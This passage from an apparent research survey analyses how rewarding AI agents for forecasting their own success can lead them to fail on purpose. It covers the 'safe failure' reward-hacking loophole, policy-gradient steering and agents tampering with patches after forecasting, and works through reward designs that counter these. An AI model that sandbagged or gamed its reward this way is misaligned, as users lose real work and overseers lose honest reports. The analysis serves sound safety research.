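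If the maximum reward is 10, she does best to declare a 100% chance of daytime work and then work in the daytime whatever the weather. When it rains, she gives up night work, which would be worth 8 to her, but gets a reward of 10 for doing what she declared. This strategy becomes best once the maximum reward exceeds about 8.5, because the extra reward for a 100% forecast is then worth more to her than the freedom to respond to rain.

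Oka and colleagues prove that a worker's best declaration is always self-fulfilling if the company uses a strictly proper scoring rule, and that under any other rule, some worker's best declaration is not. Whatever the worker plans to do, a strictly proper rule pays her most for declaring it truthfully, so if her declaration didn't match her plan, she could earn more by changing only the declaration. They also show that she never needs to randomise, and that the value she gives up is at most the largest reward.

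A coding agent is more like this worker than like the newspaper. It chooses both its patch and its forecast, so it can influence the outcome without misreporting, by doing worse work and describing that work accurately. Oka and colleagues also mention an example even closer to induced failure, from earlier research by Shi, Conitzer and Guo, in which a worker might deliberately delay a project to make her own prediction come true.

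The comparison has limits, because the worker can guarantee that she works in the daytime, whereas the agent can guarantee failure but usually not success. The company also gains from predictability because it can plan around the worker's schedule, but a user gains very little from a patch that is certain to fail.

### Influence through the agent's own work

In the bank example, the forecast affects the outcome only through the people who read it, so hiding it from them would remove the effect. But a coding agent has already seen its own forecast, so hiding it from users doesn't stop the agent from acting on it.

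The theory also assumes that f stays fixed while the forecaster learns. An agent's forecast and its work come from the same parameters, so each training step can change both q and f. A developer who measures a weak influence before training can't assume it will stay weak. This makes the repaired scoring rules less dependable, because they need a known limit on L.

A forecast can lower an agent's chance of success during training, because the reward can reinforce failed attempts that came with low forecasts. This can happen even when the agent writes its forecast last, because the reward applies to the whole attempt and reinforces the poor work along with the forecast.

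A forecast can also affect the work just by being written down. A language model generates each token based on the text before it, so if the agent begins with "I have a 5% chance of fixing this bug", that sentence becomes part of the input for everything it writes next. Text that opens by expecting failure may often continue with a half-hearted attempt, and the model may reproduce that pattern. It might instead take extra care, and the low forecast would then raise the chance of success. Neither effect depends on a reward for forecasting, so both could appear in a model that nobody has trained to forecast.

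The two effects can reinforce each other. Suppose a written forecast influences the later work with α = 0.5, and p is 0.4. A forecast of 0% then earns 0.04 more on average than a forecast of 40%. Training would make the low forecast more likely even if it adjusted only the forecast tokens. The patch would still get worse, because it would follow a more pessimistic forecast. The model in Li and colleagues' experiment stated its confidence before its answer, so this effect may have contributed to its collapse.

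### Whether gradient training steers the outcome

Researchers disagree about whether training on forecast accuracy produces a model that steers outcomes. Some argue that a capable predictor will learn how its forecasts affect the world, and that training will then favour whichever self-fulfilling forecast scores best. Others object that gradient descent, which improves a model through many small adjustments, only moves each forecast closer to what was observed. Suppose a model gives event A a 70% chance and event B a 30% chance, and its forecast causes them to occur at those rates. The forecast already matches the frequencies, so training doesn't shift it towards B, even if B would be easier to predict.

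Treutlein and Hudson, who also worked on the paper by Oesterheld and colleagues, show that the answer depends on how the algorithm calculates its adjustments. Under the Brier score, the slope of the expected loss is

2(q − f(q)) + f′(q)(1 − 2q)

where f′(q) is the slope of f. The first term depends on how inaccurate the forecast is. The second comes from the forecast's effect on the outcome, and is the part that rewards steering.

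Some algorithms treat the observed outcome as fixed and calculate how a slightly different forecast would have scored against it. On average, their updates follow only the accuracy term. Treutlein and Hudson describe this as a *stop-gradient* because no gradient passes through f. Ordinary supervised training on recorded outcomes works this way.

The difference can be large. In the example with p = 0.4 and an influence of 0.5, a forecaster that starts at 0% succeeds 20% of the time. If it repeatedly replaces its forecast with the observed rate, it moves to 20%, 30% and 35%, and settles at the honest forecast of 40%. An algorithm that follows both terms moves down to 0% even if it starts at 40%, because the full slope is 0.1 everywhere.

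Following only the accuracy term doesn't guarantee a good outcome either, because the starting forecast determines which fixed point the forecaster reaches. In the bank example, a forecaster that starts at 50% drifts down to the fixed point at 10%, while one that starts at 70% drifts up to 90%. Treutlein and Hudson still consider this safer than steering, because the forecasts are honest and training doesn't select the fixed point based on its score.

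Self-forecasting agents usually learn through *policy gradient* methods instead, such as GRPO, which strengthen or weaken an attempt's tokens according to its reward. Each forecast's reward depends on the outcome that followed, so it includes any effect the forecast had on that outcome, such as a low forecast making failure more predictable. Treutlein and Hudson conclude that policy gradients optimise the full expected score, including the steering term. Tan and colleagues measured near-zero accuracy after training on forecasts alone, which fits this conclusion, but training could also have changed the answers directly rather than through the forecasts.

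Policy gradients still move in small steps, so they may not find the best-scoring forecast. With p = 0.4 and a stronger influence of 0.75, a forecast of 0% has a loss of 0.10, a forecast of 100% has a loss of 0.15, and forecasts near 55% score worst. A forecaster that starts at 40% would move down to 0% and succeed 10% of the time. One that starts at 60% would move up to 100% and succeed 85% of the time, although a forecast of 0% would have scored better.

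A developer can also bring back steering by accident. Treutlein and Hudson give the example of a search over training settings that keeps the version with the best total score. Even if each version follows only the accuracy term, the search compares scores that include the outcomes each version helped produce. A developer who saved several versions of a coding agent and kept the one with the lowest Brier score could therefore select the agent that failed most predictably.

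## Making success pay more than failure under any forecast

A developer can remove the incentive to fail by paying enough for success. Suppose a coding agent earns the task reward R for a patch that passes and loses λ(q − c)² for its forecast. It then receives

after a pass: R − λ(1 − q)²

after a failure: −λq²

A pass therefore pays more than a failure by

R − λ + 2λq

This gap is smallest at a forecast of 0%, where it is R − λ. So if R is greater than λ, success earns a higher total reward than failure after every possible forecast, a condition called *task dominance*. For other scoring rules, task dominance requires that R plus λ times the score after a success exceed λ times the score after a failure for every forecast q.

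Task dominance also prevents the agent from gaining by lowering its forecast and its effort together. Suppose an agent plans to submit an empty patch and forecast 0%, which would give it a reward of 0. If it makes a real attempt but keeps the forecast, its expected reward rises by (R − λ) times its chance of success. If it then raises the forecast to its true chance of success, its expected reward rises again because the scoring rule is proper. Even a poorly calibrated agent that forecasts 90% for every bug gets a higher reward for a pass than for a failure.

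### How much the weight matters on hard tasks

An agent that forecasts honestly has an expected reward of Rp − λp(1 − p). With R set to 1, this gives:

| Chance of success p | Task reward only | λ = 1/3 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.034 | 0.003 | −0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.070 | 0.010 | −0.080 |
| 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.063 | −0.125 |
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.250 | 0 |
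| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.688 | 0.563 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With λ at 2, the expected reward falls as p rises from 0 to 0.25, then climbs back to zero at 0.5. On a bug that the agent fixes less than 25% of the time, every small improvement lowers its expected reward, so gradual training pushes its success rate down. Between 25% and 50%, small improvements raise the expected reward, but certain failure still gives a higher one. The agent could keep trying to fix such a bug for much of training, then learn to give up on it after happening to produce a few refusals.

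With λ at 1, the expected reward is p². It rises with p, but only slowly for hard tasks. Raising the chance of success from 5% to 10% adds 0.05 to the expected reward when only task success is rewarded, but 0.0075 when λ is 1. With λ at 1/3, the expected reward is (2p + p²)/3, and the same improvement adds 0.036.

Suppose a serious attempt lowers the agent's reward by 0.01, perhaps because the developer deducts a little for every token. With λ at 1, an attempt is worth making only if p² is above 0.01, so the agent does best to give up on any bug it has less than a 10% chance of fixing. With λ at 1/3, that threshold falls to about 1.5%. Setting R equal to λ removes the reward for failing, but a developer who wants an agent to persist with hard bugs needs R to be well above λ.

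Hard tasks cause a second problem under GRPO. When every attempt in a group fails, the update depends only on the forecasts, and raising R doesn't change it. If the agent has a 5% chance of fixing a bug and makes eight attempts, all eight fail 66% of the time. If the algorithm subtracts the group average without dividing by the spread, the rare successes outweigh the push towards low forecasts on average, but only if the agent makes enough attempts to produce some. Making 32 attempts instead of eight lowers the chance that all fail to 19%.

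Groups in which every attempt has the same outcome can also be useful for training. Hathidara found that an agent trained on household tasks got better at recognising at its first step which tasks it would fail. The AUROC of its first forecast, made before any feedback from the environment, rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70. Hathidara attributes this to these groups, because they move all the forecasts for a task towards the shared outcome.

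### Why the logarithmic score needs a limit

Under the logarithmic score, a pass pays more than a failure by R + λ ln(q/(1 − q)). The logarithm falls without limit as q approaches zero, so at a low enough forecast failure pays more, however large R is. With R and λ both at 1 and a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.8 ln 0.8 ≈ −0.30

while certain failure with a forecast of 0% earns 0. Tan and colleagues calculate that the honest attempt comes out ahead only if the chance of success is above about 65%, compared with 50% for the Brier score at double weight. This fits their results on the easy questions in HotpotQA-Modified, where the logarithmic score did far more damage to accuracy.

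A larger task reward reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If R is five times λ, certain failure yields more total reward only on tasks with less than about a 1.8% chance of success.

The developer can also limit the forecasts so that success earns more reward than failure at every allowed forecast. If the agent may only report between 1% and 99%, the gap between the two rewards is smallest at 1%, where it is R − 4.6λ. Task dominance then holds if R is more than 4.6 times λ. With limits of 5% and 95%, a ratio of 2.95 is enough. The limits don't help unless the developer also makes this ratio high enough. With R and λ both at 1, an agent that fails on purpose and reports 1% still loses only 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the honest attempt. The limits also force an agent with a one-in-a-thousand chance of success to overstate that chance.

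Tan and colleagues tested this fix. Their model reported an integer from 0 to 100, which they converted so that the lowest possible forecast was about 0.5%, and they set R to about 5.3 times λ. On all four datasets and at every level of difficulty, accuracy stayed within 1.2 percentage points of the accuracy from training on correctness alone. With R equal to λ, the same score had reduced accuracy on DeepMath to almost zero.

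### RLCR's theorem and results

Damani and colleagues prove a general version of the condition in a two-part theorem about RLCR, their method of training on correctness and the Brier score together. First, for any answer the model might give, its expected reward is highest if it forecasts that answer's true chance of being right. Second, if it forecasts honestly, its expected reward is highest for the answer most likely to be right. The first part holds for any proper scoring rule, but the second holds only if the penalty after a right answer never exceeds the penalty after a wrong one, at the same forecast, by more than R/λ. For the Brier score the largest difference is 1, so equal weights just meet this condition.

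The theorem identifies the behaviour with the highest reward, but training may not find it. Damani and colleagues therefore compared RLCR with correctness-only training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B separately on 20,000 HotpotQA questions and 15,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each question or problem, and left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards.

| Training data | Test data | Accuracy, correctness only | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, correctness only | ECE, RLCR |
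|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 62.1% | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 53.9% | 56.2% | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 52.5% | 50.9% | 0.49 | 0.25 |

RLCR made the forecasts much better with almost no loss of accuracy. The 0.9-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance, since the HotpotQA test had 1,000 questions. The forecasts also became informative, with an AUROC of 0.69 instead of 0.50. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When Damani and colleagues asked the correctness-trained model to analyse its uncertainty before forecasting, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

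One variant did lose accuracy. Before reinforcement learning on mathematics, the team trained it on 500 examples that included written analyses of uncertainty. This variant had the best calibration of all, but its accuracy on the five other datasets fell to 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for the same forecast reward without the extra stage. The extra stage therefore probably caused the loss. Damani and colleagues suggest that the model forgot some of what it knew.

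Average accuracy can hide failures on hard questions, so Tan and colleagues' breakdown by difficulty is a useful check. With R and λ both set to 1, their smaller model answered 20.3% of the hard questions in HotpotQA-Modified correctly, compared with 21.0% after correctness-only training. On DeepMath, its accuracy was 1.4 to 2.1 points lower at each difficulty level. These drops are nothing like the collapse seen when λ was doubled.

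A later replication found a larger loss of accuracy. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained three models on mathematics with each reward and averaged their accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks. RLCR scored 54.8% against 56.9% for correctness-only training on Qwen2.5-7B, 66.0% against 66.6% on Qwen3-8B, and 52.1% against 59.5% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. On benchmarks from other subjects, the Llama model did slightly better with RLCR, at 42.1% against 40.5%. A model that had learned to give up in general would probably have done worse on both. It's unclear from the averages whether the Llama model gave up on hard mathematics problems or learned less from the training.

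### A loophole in training search agents

In *The Confidence Dichotomy*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found a much larger loss when they applied the same reward to search agents, which could query a copy of Wikipedia several times before answering a question and stating their confidence. They trained three models on a mixture of HotpotQA and Natural Questions, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. They did not train on SimpleQA Verified, the second test set in the table. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

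| Model and test set | Task reward only | λ = 1 | λ = 1/3 | Margin-separated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Natural Questions | 43.1 | 22.3 | 44.5 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Natural Questions | 61.1 | 65.2 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-4B, Natural Questions | 45.7 | 28.5 | 44.2 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SimpleQA Verified | 34.8 | 21.2 | 35.8 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SimpleQA Verified | 40.7 | 24.4 | 40.5 | 40.9 |
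| Qwen3-4B, SimpleQA Verified | 42.2 | 33.1 | 40.1 | 41.8 |

When HotpotQA is included, the agents trained with λ at 1 were less accurate than those trained on the task reward alone in eight of nine comparisons. Their forecasts still scored very well. On SimpleQA Verified, the smallest model had a Brier score of 0.027 and an AUROC of 0.98 but answered only 21% of the questions correctly. A developer who chose between these agents by the quality of their forecasts would have picked the least accurate one. Xuan and colleagues read the drop in accuracy as a sign of reward hacking, meaning that the agents exploited a flaw in the reward. The figures are consistent with an agent giving up on questions it could have answered and forecasting failure for them, but they don't prove that this happened.

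With R and λ both at 1, certain failure is never strictly better than an honest attempt, so task dominance fails only by a tie. The tie may still matter. For any forecast q and chance of success p, the expected reward is

2pq − q²

At a forecast of 0%, the expected reward is zero, whatever the value of p. A right answer earns 1 for the task and loses 1 for the forecast, and a wrong answer earns and loses nothing. If an agent's forecasts on hard questions fall to zero during training, it no longer gains anything from answering them correctly. To earn more, it has to raise its forecast and its success rate together. Xuan and colleagues call this a "safe failure" loophole.

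Reducing λ to 1/3 ensures that a right answer earns more than a wrong one under any forecast, since a right answer then earns at least 2/3 and a wrong one at most 0. In all nine comparisons, accuracy returned to within about two points of the level reached by training on the task reward alone, or exceeded it.

The tie alone doesn't explain why RLCR kept its accuracy at the same weights in Damani and colleagues' experiments. The search agents may have started with more questions that they nearly always got wrong, where p² is flattest. Damani and colleagues also removed GRPO's division by the spread. Xuan and colleagues describe their algorithm simply as GRPO. If they kept the division, every group of failed attempts would have produced a full-size update towards lower forecasts.

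The last column of the table shows a reward that Xuan and colleagues designed to keep right and wrong answers apart:

after a right answer: 1 + β₁(1 − (1 − q)²)

after a wrong answer: −β₂q²

For any positive β₁ and β₂, a right answer earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0. If β₁ = β₂ = β, the reward reduces to the weighted Brier reward with R = 1 + β and λ = β. Task dominance then holds because 1 + β is always greater than β. Setting β to 1/2 gives the λ = 1/3 reward multiplied by 1.5, which has the same incentives.

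If the coefficients differ, the reward is no longer proper. The best forecast becomes

q = β₁p / (β₁p + β₂(1 − p))

If β₂ is twice β₁, for example, an agent with a 70% chance of success does best by reporting 54%, whereas if β₁ is twice β₂, it does best by reporting 82%. A developer might accept a downward bias to counter an agent's overconfidence, but would then need to correct the forecast before anyone reads it as a probability.

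Agents trained with the margin-separated reward were slightly more accurate than those trained with λ = 1/3 in all nine comparisons, and usually better calibrated. Since both rewards satisfy task dominance, separation can't explain the difference. It may come from a different balance between the task and the forecast, from a bias introduced by unequal coefficients, or from chance. When the team replaced the copy of Wikipedia with a commercial web search service, accuracy for all three models was within one point of what training on the task reward alone achieved.

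### Comparing other forms of reward

Tan and colleagues describe every reward function that gives an agent no reason to fail or to misreport its forecast. The agent receives a reward of f(q) for a right answer and g(q) for a wrong one, where q is its forecast of success. As q rises, f must never fall and g must never rise, and their slopes must stay in the proportion that makes honest forecasting optimal. At the lowest forecast, f must also be at least as large as g. The developer needs to check this only at that point, because the gap between f and g never shrinks as q rises.

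Rewards that meet these conditions can still differ in how severely they penalize overstatement relative to understatement. Tan and colleagues tested a range of rewards that varied in this way. As expected, those more lenient towards overstatement tended to produce more confident models. Most of the rewards kept accuracy close to that of training on correctness alone.

The "Brier-log hybrid" gives a reward of q for a right answer and q + ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, where q is the model's stated confidence. It meets every condition in the theorem, yet on DeepMath its accuracy was 33%, 23% and 29% on easy, medium and hard problems, compared with 51%, 38% and 40% for equal weights on correctness and the Brier score. This may be because the expected reward for an honest attempt is only about p²/2 when the chance of success, p, is small. That is half the value under RLCR, so the model gains even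 less from trying a hard problem. The hybrid's penalty for confident mistakes also has no limit, which could make training unstable by itself. The problem depends on the data, since the hybrid's accuracy was about the same as RLCR's on BigMath and one to two points lower on HotpotQA-Modified.

Lee and Lee have the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. When the answer is right, they penalise the squared difference between the two confidence levels. When it is wrong, they penalise the square of the confidence in the reasoning. In their experiments, this recovered much of the accuracy that RLCR had lost. For instance, the Llama model's accuracy on mathematics rose from 52.1% to 56.7%.

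Stronger task dominance can't explain the recovery. If the model sets both forecasts to zero, right and wrong answers still get the same reward. The extra penalties also push the best forecast for the answer slightly below the true probability and lower the expected reward for an honest attempt. Lee and Lee varied the penalties on benchmarks outside mathematics. Accuracy was 46.0% with neither penalty, 47.1% with only the wrong-answer penalty, 47.5% with only the right-answer penalty, and 47.3% with both. These differences are small, so the improvement may come from the model attending more to its own reasoning, or partly from chance.

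The main evidence for agents that act over many steps comes from Hathidara, who gave equal weight to success and the Brier score in the household tasks. The untrained agent completed 20.1% of the tasks. After training with one of four versions of the forecast reward, it completed between 18.9% and 20.3%, and a control trained without a forecast reward completed 18.8%. The forecast reward did no visible harm, but the control didn't improve either, so this experiment can't show whether a forecast reward would impede an agent that was learning the task. In a second text-based environment, success rose from 14.6% to 26.2% with a forecast reward, so task success and forecasting can improve together.

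One of these rewards also included a small bonus for forecasts near 50%, which may have helped. With the weights in that experiment, an agent certain to fail gets the highest reward by forecasting about 14% instead of 0%. At that forecast, the reward for success is 0.29 higher than the reward for failure, so the agent never settles at the point where the two are equal.

Hathidara's comparison of six scoring rules, by contrast, could not test whether the rules induce failure, because it used recorded attempts whose outcomes the model could no longer change.

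### When the agent only claims success or failure

Many agents give no percentage and simply report that the work is done or that they couldn't do it. Four payments then cover every case. With R at 1 and λ at 0.5, they are:

| | Tests pass | Tests fail |
|---|---|---|
| Agent claims success | 1 | −0.5 |
| Agent claims failure | 0.5 | 0 |

This table satisfies task dominance, which requires a pass to earn a higher reward than a failure in each row, whatever the agent claims. It also satisfies honesty, which requires the correct claim to earn a higher reward in each column, whatever the tests show. With λ at 1, both cells in the bottom row become 0, so an agent that intends to claim failure gains nothing by doing good work. With λ at 2, the bottom row becomes −1 and 0, so the same agent does best by making the tests fail.

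The payments also determine how sure the agent must be before it claims success. With the payments in the table above, it should claim success when its chance of succeeding is above 50%. If users want that claim to mean a chance of at least 80%, the developer can pay 1 and −0.8 in the top row and 0.8 and 0 in the bottom row. Task dominance still holds because success pays more than failure in both rows.

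Kalai and colleagues propose grading language models in a way that lets them decline to answer. With a confidence threshold of 80%, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer loses 4, and "I don't know" scores 0. This discourages guessing, but a model that declines gets 0 however hard it tried. A developer can restore the incentive to try by asking the agent to submit its best patch even when it claims failure, and rewarding the patch if it passes.

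### Earlier results from economics

The same problem arose in Soviet planning. A factory manager knows better than the planners how much the factory can produce, but has a reason to propose a low target if the bonus depends on beating it. In *The New Soviet Incentive Model* (1976), Martin Weitzman analysed a bonus scheme that rewarded both an honest target and higher output. The manager earns a certain amount for each unit of the proposed target and a smaller amount for each unit produced above it, but loses a larger amount for each unit of shortfall.

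Suppose a factory manager's bonus is 2 roubles per unit of the target, plus 1 rouble for each unit produced above it or minus 3 roubles for each unit short of it. If the factory can make 100 units, a target of 100 earns 200 roubles. A target of 90 earns 190 (180 plus 10), and a target of 110 also earns 190 (220 minus 30), so the honest target is best. Whatever the target, each extra unit of output adds at least 1 rouble, so the manager never gains by producing less to match a low target. If output is uncertain, the best target depends on the three amounts. Here it is the median, the level the factory has an even chance of exceeding.

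Shi, Conitzer and Guo studied forecasters who can affect the outcome in *Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions* (2009). They call a scoring rule *principal-aligned* if it never rewards a forecaster for making things worse for the principal, the person who pays for the forecast. With one forecaster and two outcomes, this means the expected reward for an honest forecast must never fall as success becomes more likely. RLCR's theorem requires the same condition.

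They also show that with n forecasters, an aligned mechanism may have to pay out on the order of n times as much as one without this protection. Intuitively, if any one of ten employees could ruin a product launch, each needs a large enough personal stake in its success. A developer who trains an agent doesn't pay the reward in money, but a larger R makes accurate forecasting harder to learn because the forecast accounts for a smaller share of the reward. In the experiments by Xuan and colleagues, the smallest model's ECE on Natural Questions was 0.31 with λ at 1/3 and 0.09 with λ at 1. Part of that difference is misleading, however, because the agent trained with λ at 1 failed more often and more predictably.

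In *Decision Scoring Rules* (2020), Oesterheld and Conitzer consider an expert who recommends an action and forecasts how well it will turn out. The principal follows the recommendation and sees only the result of that action. For an outcome of success or failure, the rules that reward both the best recommendation and an honest forecast have the form

s(q, c) = h(q)(c − q) + the area under h between 0 and q

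plus a constant, where h is never negative and never falls. If h(q) is 2q, the formula becomes 2qc − q², which is exactly RLCR's reward.

This form has a simple interpretation as an investment. Imagine that the agent can buy shares in its own patch, each worth 1 if the patch passes and nothing if it fails. The price rises steadily from 0 to 1 as it buys, and a forecast of q means that it buys until the price reaches q. Under RLCR it ends up with 2q shares. An agent that forecasts 0% owns no shares, so it doesn't benefit if the patch passes. The general reward can be written as

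(R − λ)c + λ(2qc − q²)

Setting R above λ gives the agent R − λ free shares before it makes any forecast. It then has a stake in success even on tasks it expects to fail.

### Where the agent can still gain by doing worse

Task dominance compares a pass with a failure at the same forecast. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose the method with the higher success rate, because a less successful method may produce better forecasts. In the earlier example, one repair method fixes 60% of bugs unpredictably, and another fixes 40% but lets the agent tell which of its patches will pass. If the agent must choose a method before it learns which kind of bug it has, its expected reward under RLCR is 0.6² = 0.36 for the first method and 0.40 for the second.

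With λ at 1/3, the first method is worth 0.52 and the second is still worth 0.40, so the agent chooses the better one. In general, the agent can gain from a worse method only if that method lowers its success rate by less than λ/(4R). This limit is 25 percentage points when R equals λ, and about 8 when R is three times λ. RLCR's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it compares answers whose probabilities of being correct are already available to the model.

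A larger task reward can also distort the forecast if the forecast affects the work. In Chan's formula for this influence, with a starting chance of success of 40% and an influence of 0.25, the Brier score alone makes 35% the best report. With R and λ both at 1, the best report is 60%, and the agent then succeeds 45% of the time. With R at 3, the best report is 100%, and the agent succeeds 55% of the time. The agent no longer has a reason to fail, but it now gains by exaggerating, because a confident forecast improves its chance of earning the task reward. Raising R further strengthens that incentive, so the developer has to stop the forecast from influencing the work.

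## Asking for the forecast after the work is submitted

A developer can keep a forecast from influencing the work by asking for it after the agent submits the work, when the forecast can no longer make the agent try harder or give up. For example, after a coding agent submits a patch, the system locks the patch and then prompts the agent to estimate how likely it is to pass.

The timing also changes what the forecast is about:

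| When the system asks | Question for the agent | What the agent can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Before work starts | Can I do this? | The whole patch |
| During the work | Will this succeed if I carry on? | The rest of the patch |
| After the submission is locked | Did this work? | Only the forecast |

A late forecast is about one particular patch, rather than every patch the agent might write. If the agent fixes a certain bug half the time, its best early forecast is 50%. If it can recognise its good patches, it might later give one patch 95% and another 5%.

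Forecasts during the work give the agent the most opportunities to make its own predictions come true. Suppose the system asks for n forecasts, scores each against the final result, and adds up the penalties. A pass then pays more than a failure by

R − nλ + 2λ(q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ)

If all the forecasts are 0%, the difference is R − nλ, so task dominance requires R to be greater than nλ. With 20 forecasts and λ at 0.1, R has to exceed 2. A developer who averages the penalties instead of adding them only needs R to exceed λ.

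### A game in two steps

With a late forecast, the agent first decides what to submit and then what to forecast. The easiest way to find its best strategy is to start with the choice of forecast.

Once the agent has submitted its patch, the patch's chance of success p, given everything the agent knows, no longer depends on the forecast q, so a proper scoring rule rewards honesty again. In Chan's formula, with a starting chance of 40% and an influence of 0.5, the best early forecast under the Brier score is 0%, which lowers the agent's success rate to 20%. With a late forecast, the best report is 40% and the agent succeeds 40% of the time. Forecasting late also removes the incentive to exaggerate that a large task reward can create, because a confident forecast can no longer improve the patch.

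The first choice is harder to fix. An agent that expects to answer honestly still scores −0.21 on average for its best work, which has a 70% chance of success, and 0 for an empty patch. If the developer rewards only the forecast, the agent does best to submit the empty patch and truthfully answer 0% when asked.

Asking for the forecast after the work is submitted therefore stops the forecast from influencing the work, but the forecast reward can still influence it. As before, if that reward applies to the whole attempt, this can happen even if the agent doesn't plan ahead. The developer still needs task dominance, or a way to keep the forecast reward from affecting how the agent is trained to do the work.

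Asking for the forecast after submission can weaken the incentive to fail if the agent learns something from looking at its finished work. Suppose it can separate the two thirds of its patches that have a 95% chance of passing from the third that have a 20% chance. The overall success rate is still 70%, but the expected loss falls from 0.21 to 0.085, so the agent gains less than half as much by failing on purpose.

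Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, trained a model to answer an open-ended question and then predict the scores from 0 to 9 that a judge model would give the answer on five qualities, such as helpfulness. In the reinforcement learning phase, a single reward for good answers and accurate predictions applies to both the answer and the predictions. Answers didn't get worse on LC AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of open-ended instructions, where their average quality was 0.792 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.788 for the untrained model. However, the reward for quality may explain this, and training alternates between this phase and one that trains only the predicted scores, so the result doesn't show that forecasting after answering prevents induced failure.

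### Keeping the submission locked

The argument for honesty in the second step holds only if the forecast can't affect the result. If the agent can still edit its patch after forecasting, it could forecast 0% and then delete a line so that the patch fails. It could also leave a program running in the background that changes the files later. The safest approach is for the system to copy the patch before asking for the forecast, then test the copy in a fresh environment.

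A forecast can still change the outcome if it determines whether the agent gets a second attempt. Suppose a patch has a 30% chance of passing, the system allows a retry after any forecast below 50%, and the retry raises the overall chance of success to 60%. If the developer scores the first forecast against the final result, an honest forecast of 30% looks too low. The developer can avoid this by scoring each forecast against the test result for the patch it described, which requires testing rejected patches too.

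The system also has to withhold the test results until it has recorded the forecast. An agent that has seen the results can copy them, and it then learns nothing about judging its own work. Error logs or the running time of the tests could also reveal the results. In their experiments, Kaddour and colleagues gave the forecasting agents read-only access to prevent them from seeing test results.

If a person or another model, rather than a set of tests, verifies the work, that reviewer shouldn't see the forecast. A reviewer who reads "5% chance of success" may look harder for faults or reject a borderline patch, and the forecast would then influence the verdict even though the patch hasn't changed.

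### Asking on a random fraction of tasks

A developer could also ask for forecasts on only some tasks, chosen at random after the agent has submitted its work. If the system asks on a fraction m of tasks, an honest attempt has an expected reward of

Rp − mλp(1 − p)

and certain failure still earns 0. The gain from failing is therefore mλp(1 − p) − Rp. The table shows this gain for an agent rewarded only for its forecasts, and for one that also receives a task reward but works on a hard bug.

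| Fraction of tasks with a question | No task reward, λ = 1, p = 0.7 | R = 1, λ = 2, p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.210 | 0.080 |
| 50% | 0.105 | −0.010 |
| 25% | 0.053 | −0.055 |
| 10% | 0.021 | −0.082 |

Without a task reward, the gain shrinks in proportion to m but never disappears, so the agent's best strategy is still to fail every task. With a task reward, succeeding scores higher on average than failing, whatever the forecast, when R is greater than mλ. In the last column, that requires asking for a forecast on fewer than half the tasks.

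If the agent doesn't know in advance which tasks will include a forecast, it can't fail only on those tasks, but it can still learn that failing raises its average reward. Training reinforces whatever has scored well over thousands of tasks, and some of those scores include a forecast reward. Asking for a forecast on a tenth of tasks affects the agent's work about as much, on average, as asking every time with λ a tenth as large. A developer who multiplies λ by ten to make up for the missing forecasts therefore restores the full incentive to fail.

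Under standard GRPO, however, asking for forecasts on a random subset of tasks can help where lowering λ doesn't, because λ has no effect on the update from a group in which every attempt fails. If the system asks on only a tenth of tasks, nine in ten of these groups produce no update. The system has to ask about every attempt in a group or none. Otherwise, the attempts it asked about would score lower than the others just because their forecasts could lose points.

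### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast made after the work is submitted can't help anyone decide whether to start the task. A developer who needs the forecast earlier can instead hide it from the system that does the work. A similar proposal exists for *oracles*, AI systems that only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) worry that a capable oracle would choose its answers for their effect on readers, so they propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which earns a reward only when nobody reads its answer.

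Most of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before people read the answer. Occasionally, at random, the system hides the answer from everyone, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the outcome and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. Since a hidden answer can't change the outcome, the oracle maximizes its expected score by reporting what it expects to happen if nobody reads the answer.

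*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) describes the design as a coin flip between a "read mode", in which the oracle gets no reward, and a "reward mode", in which nobody reads its answer. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive for self-fulfilling answers because the reward depends on a world where nobody reads the answer, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the real world.

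Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw a prediction, each company made a fixed profit. When the prediction was public, the company made 70% of that profit plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 without a prediction therefore made 7.8 after a public prediction of 6. The correct public prediction for that company was 10.5. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for public ones.

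*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) bases an objection on this gap. Someone who asks an oracle a question intends to read the answer, so an answer that assumes nobody will read it describes the wrong situation. The paper instead asks what will happen once someone has read the answer, which brings back the problem of several fixed points.

The objection matters less for some uses of a coding agent's forecasts. Before work starts, the system can copy the conversation, ask the copy for a forecast, and continue the original conversation without the forecast in it. This estimates how likely the agent is to fix the bug if nobody acts on the forecast, which a user needs to know when deciding whether to give it the job. If the user responds to the forecast in some other way, it may no longer match the chance of success. For example, if a 30% forecast leads an engineer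 to help and the patch then has an 80% chance of passing, the forecast will look wrong even if it was right about the agent working alone.

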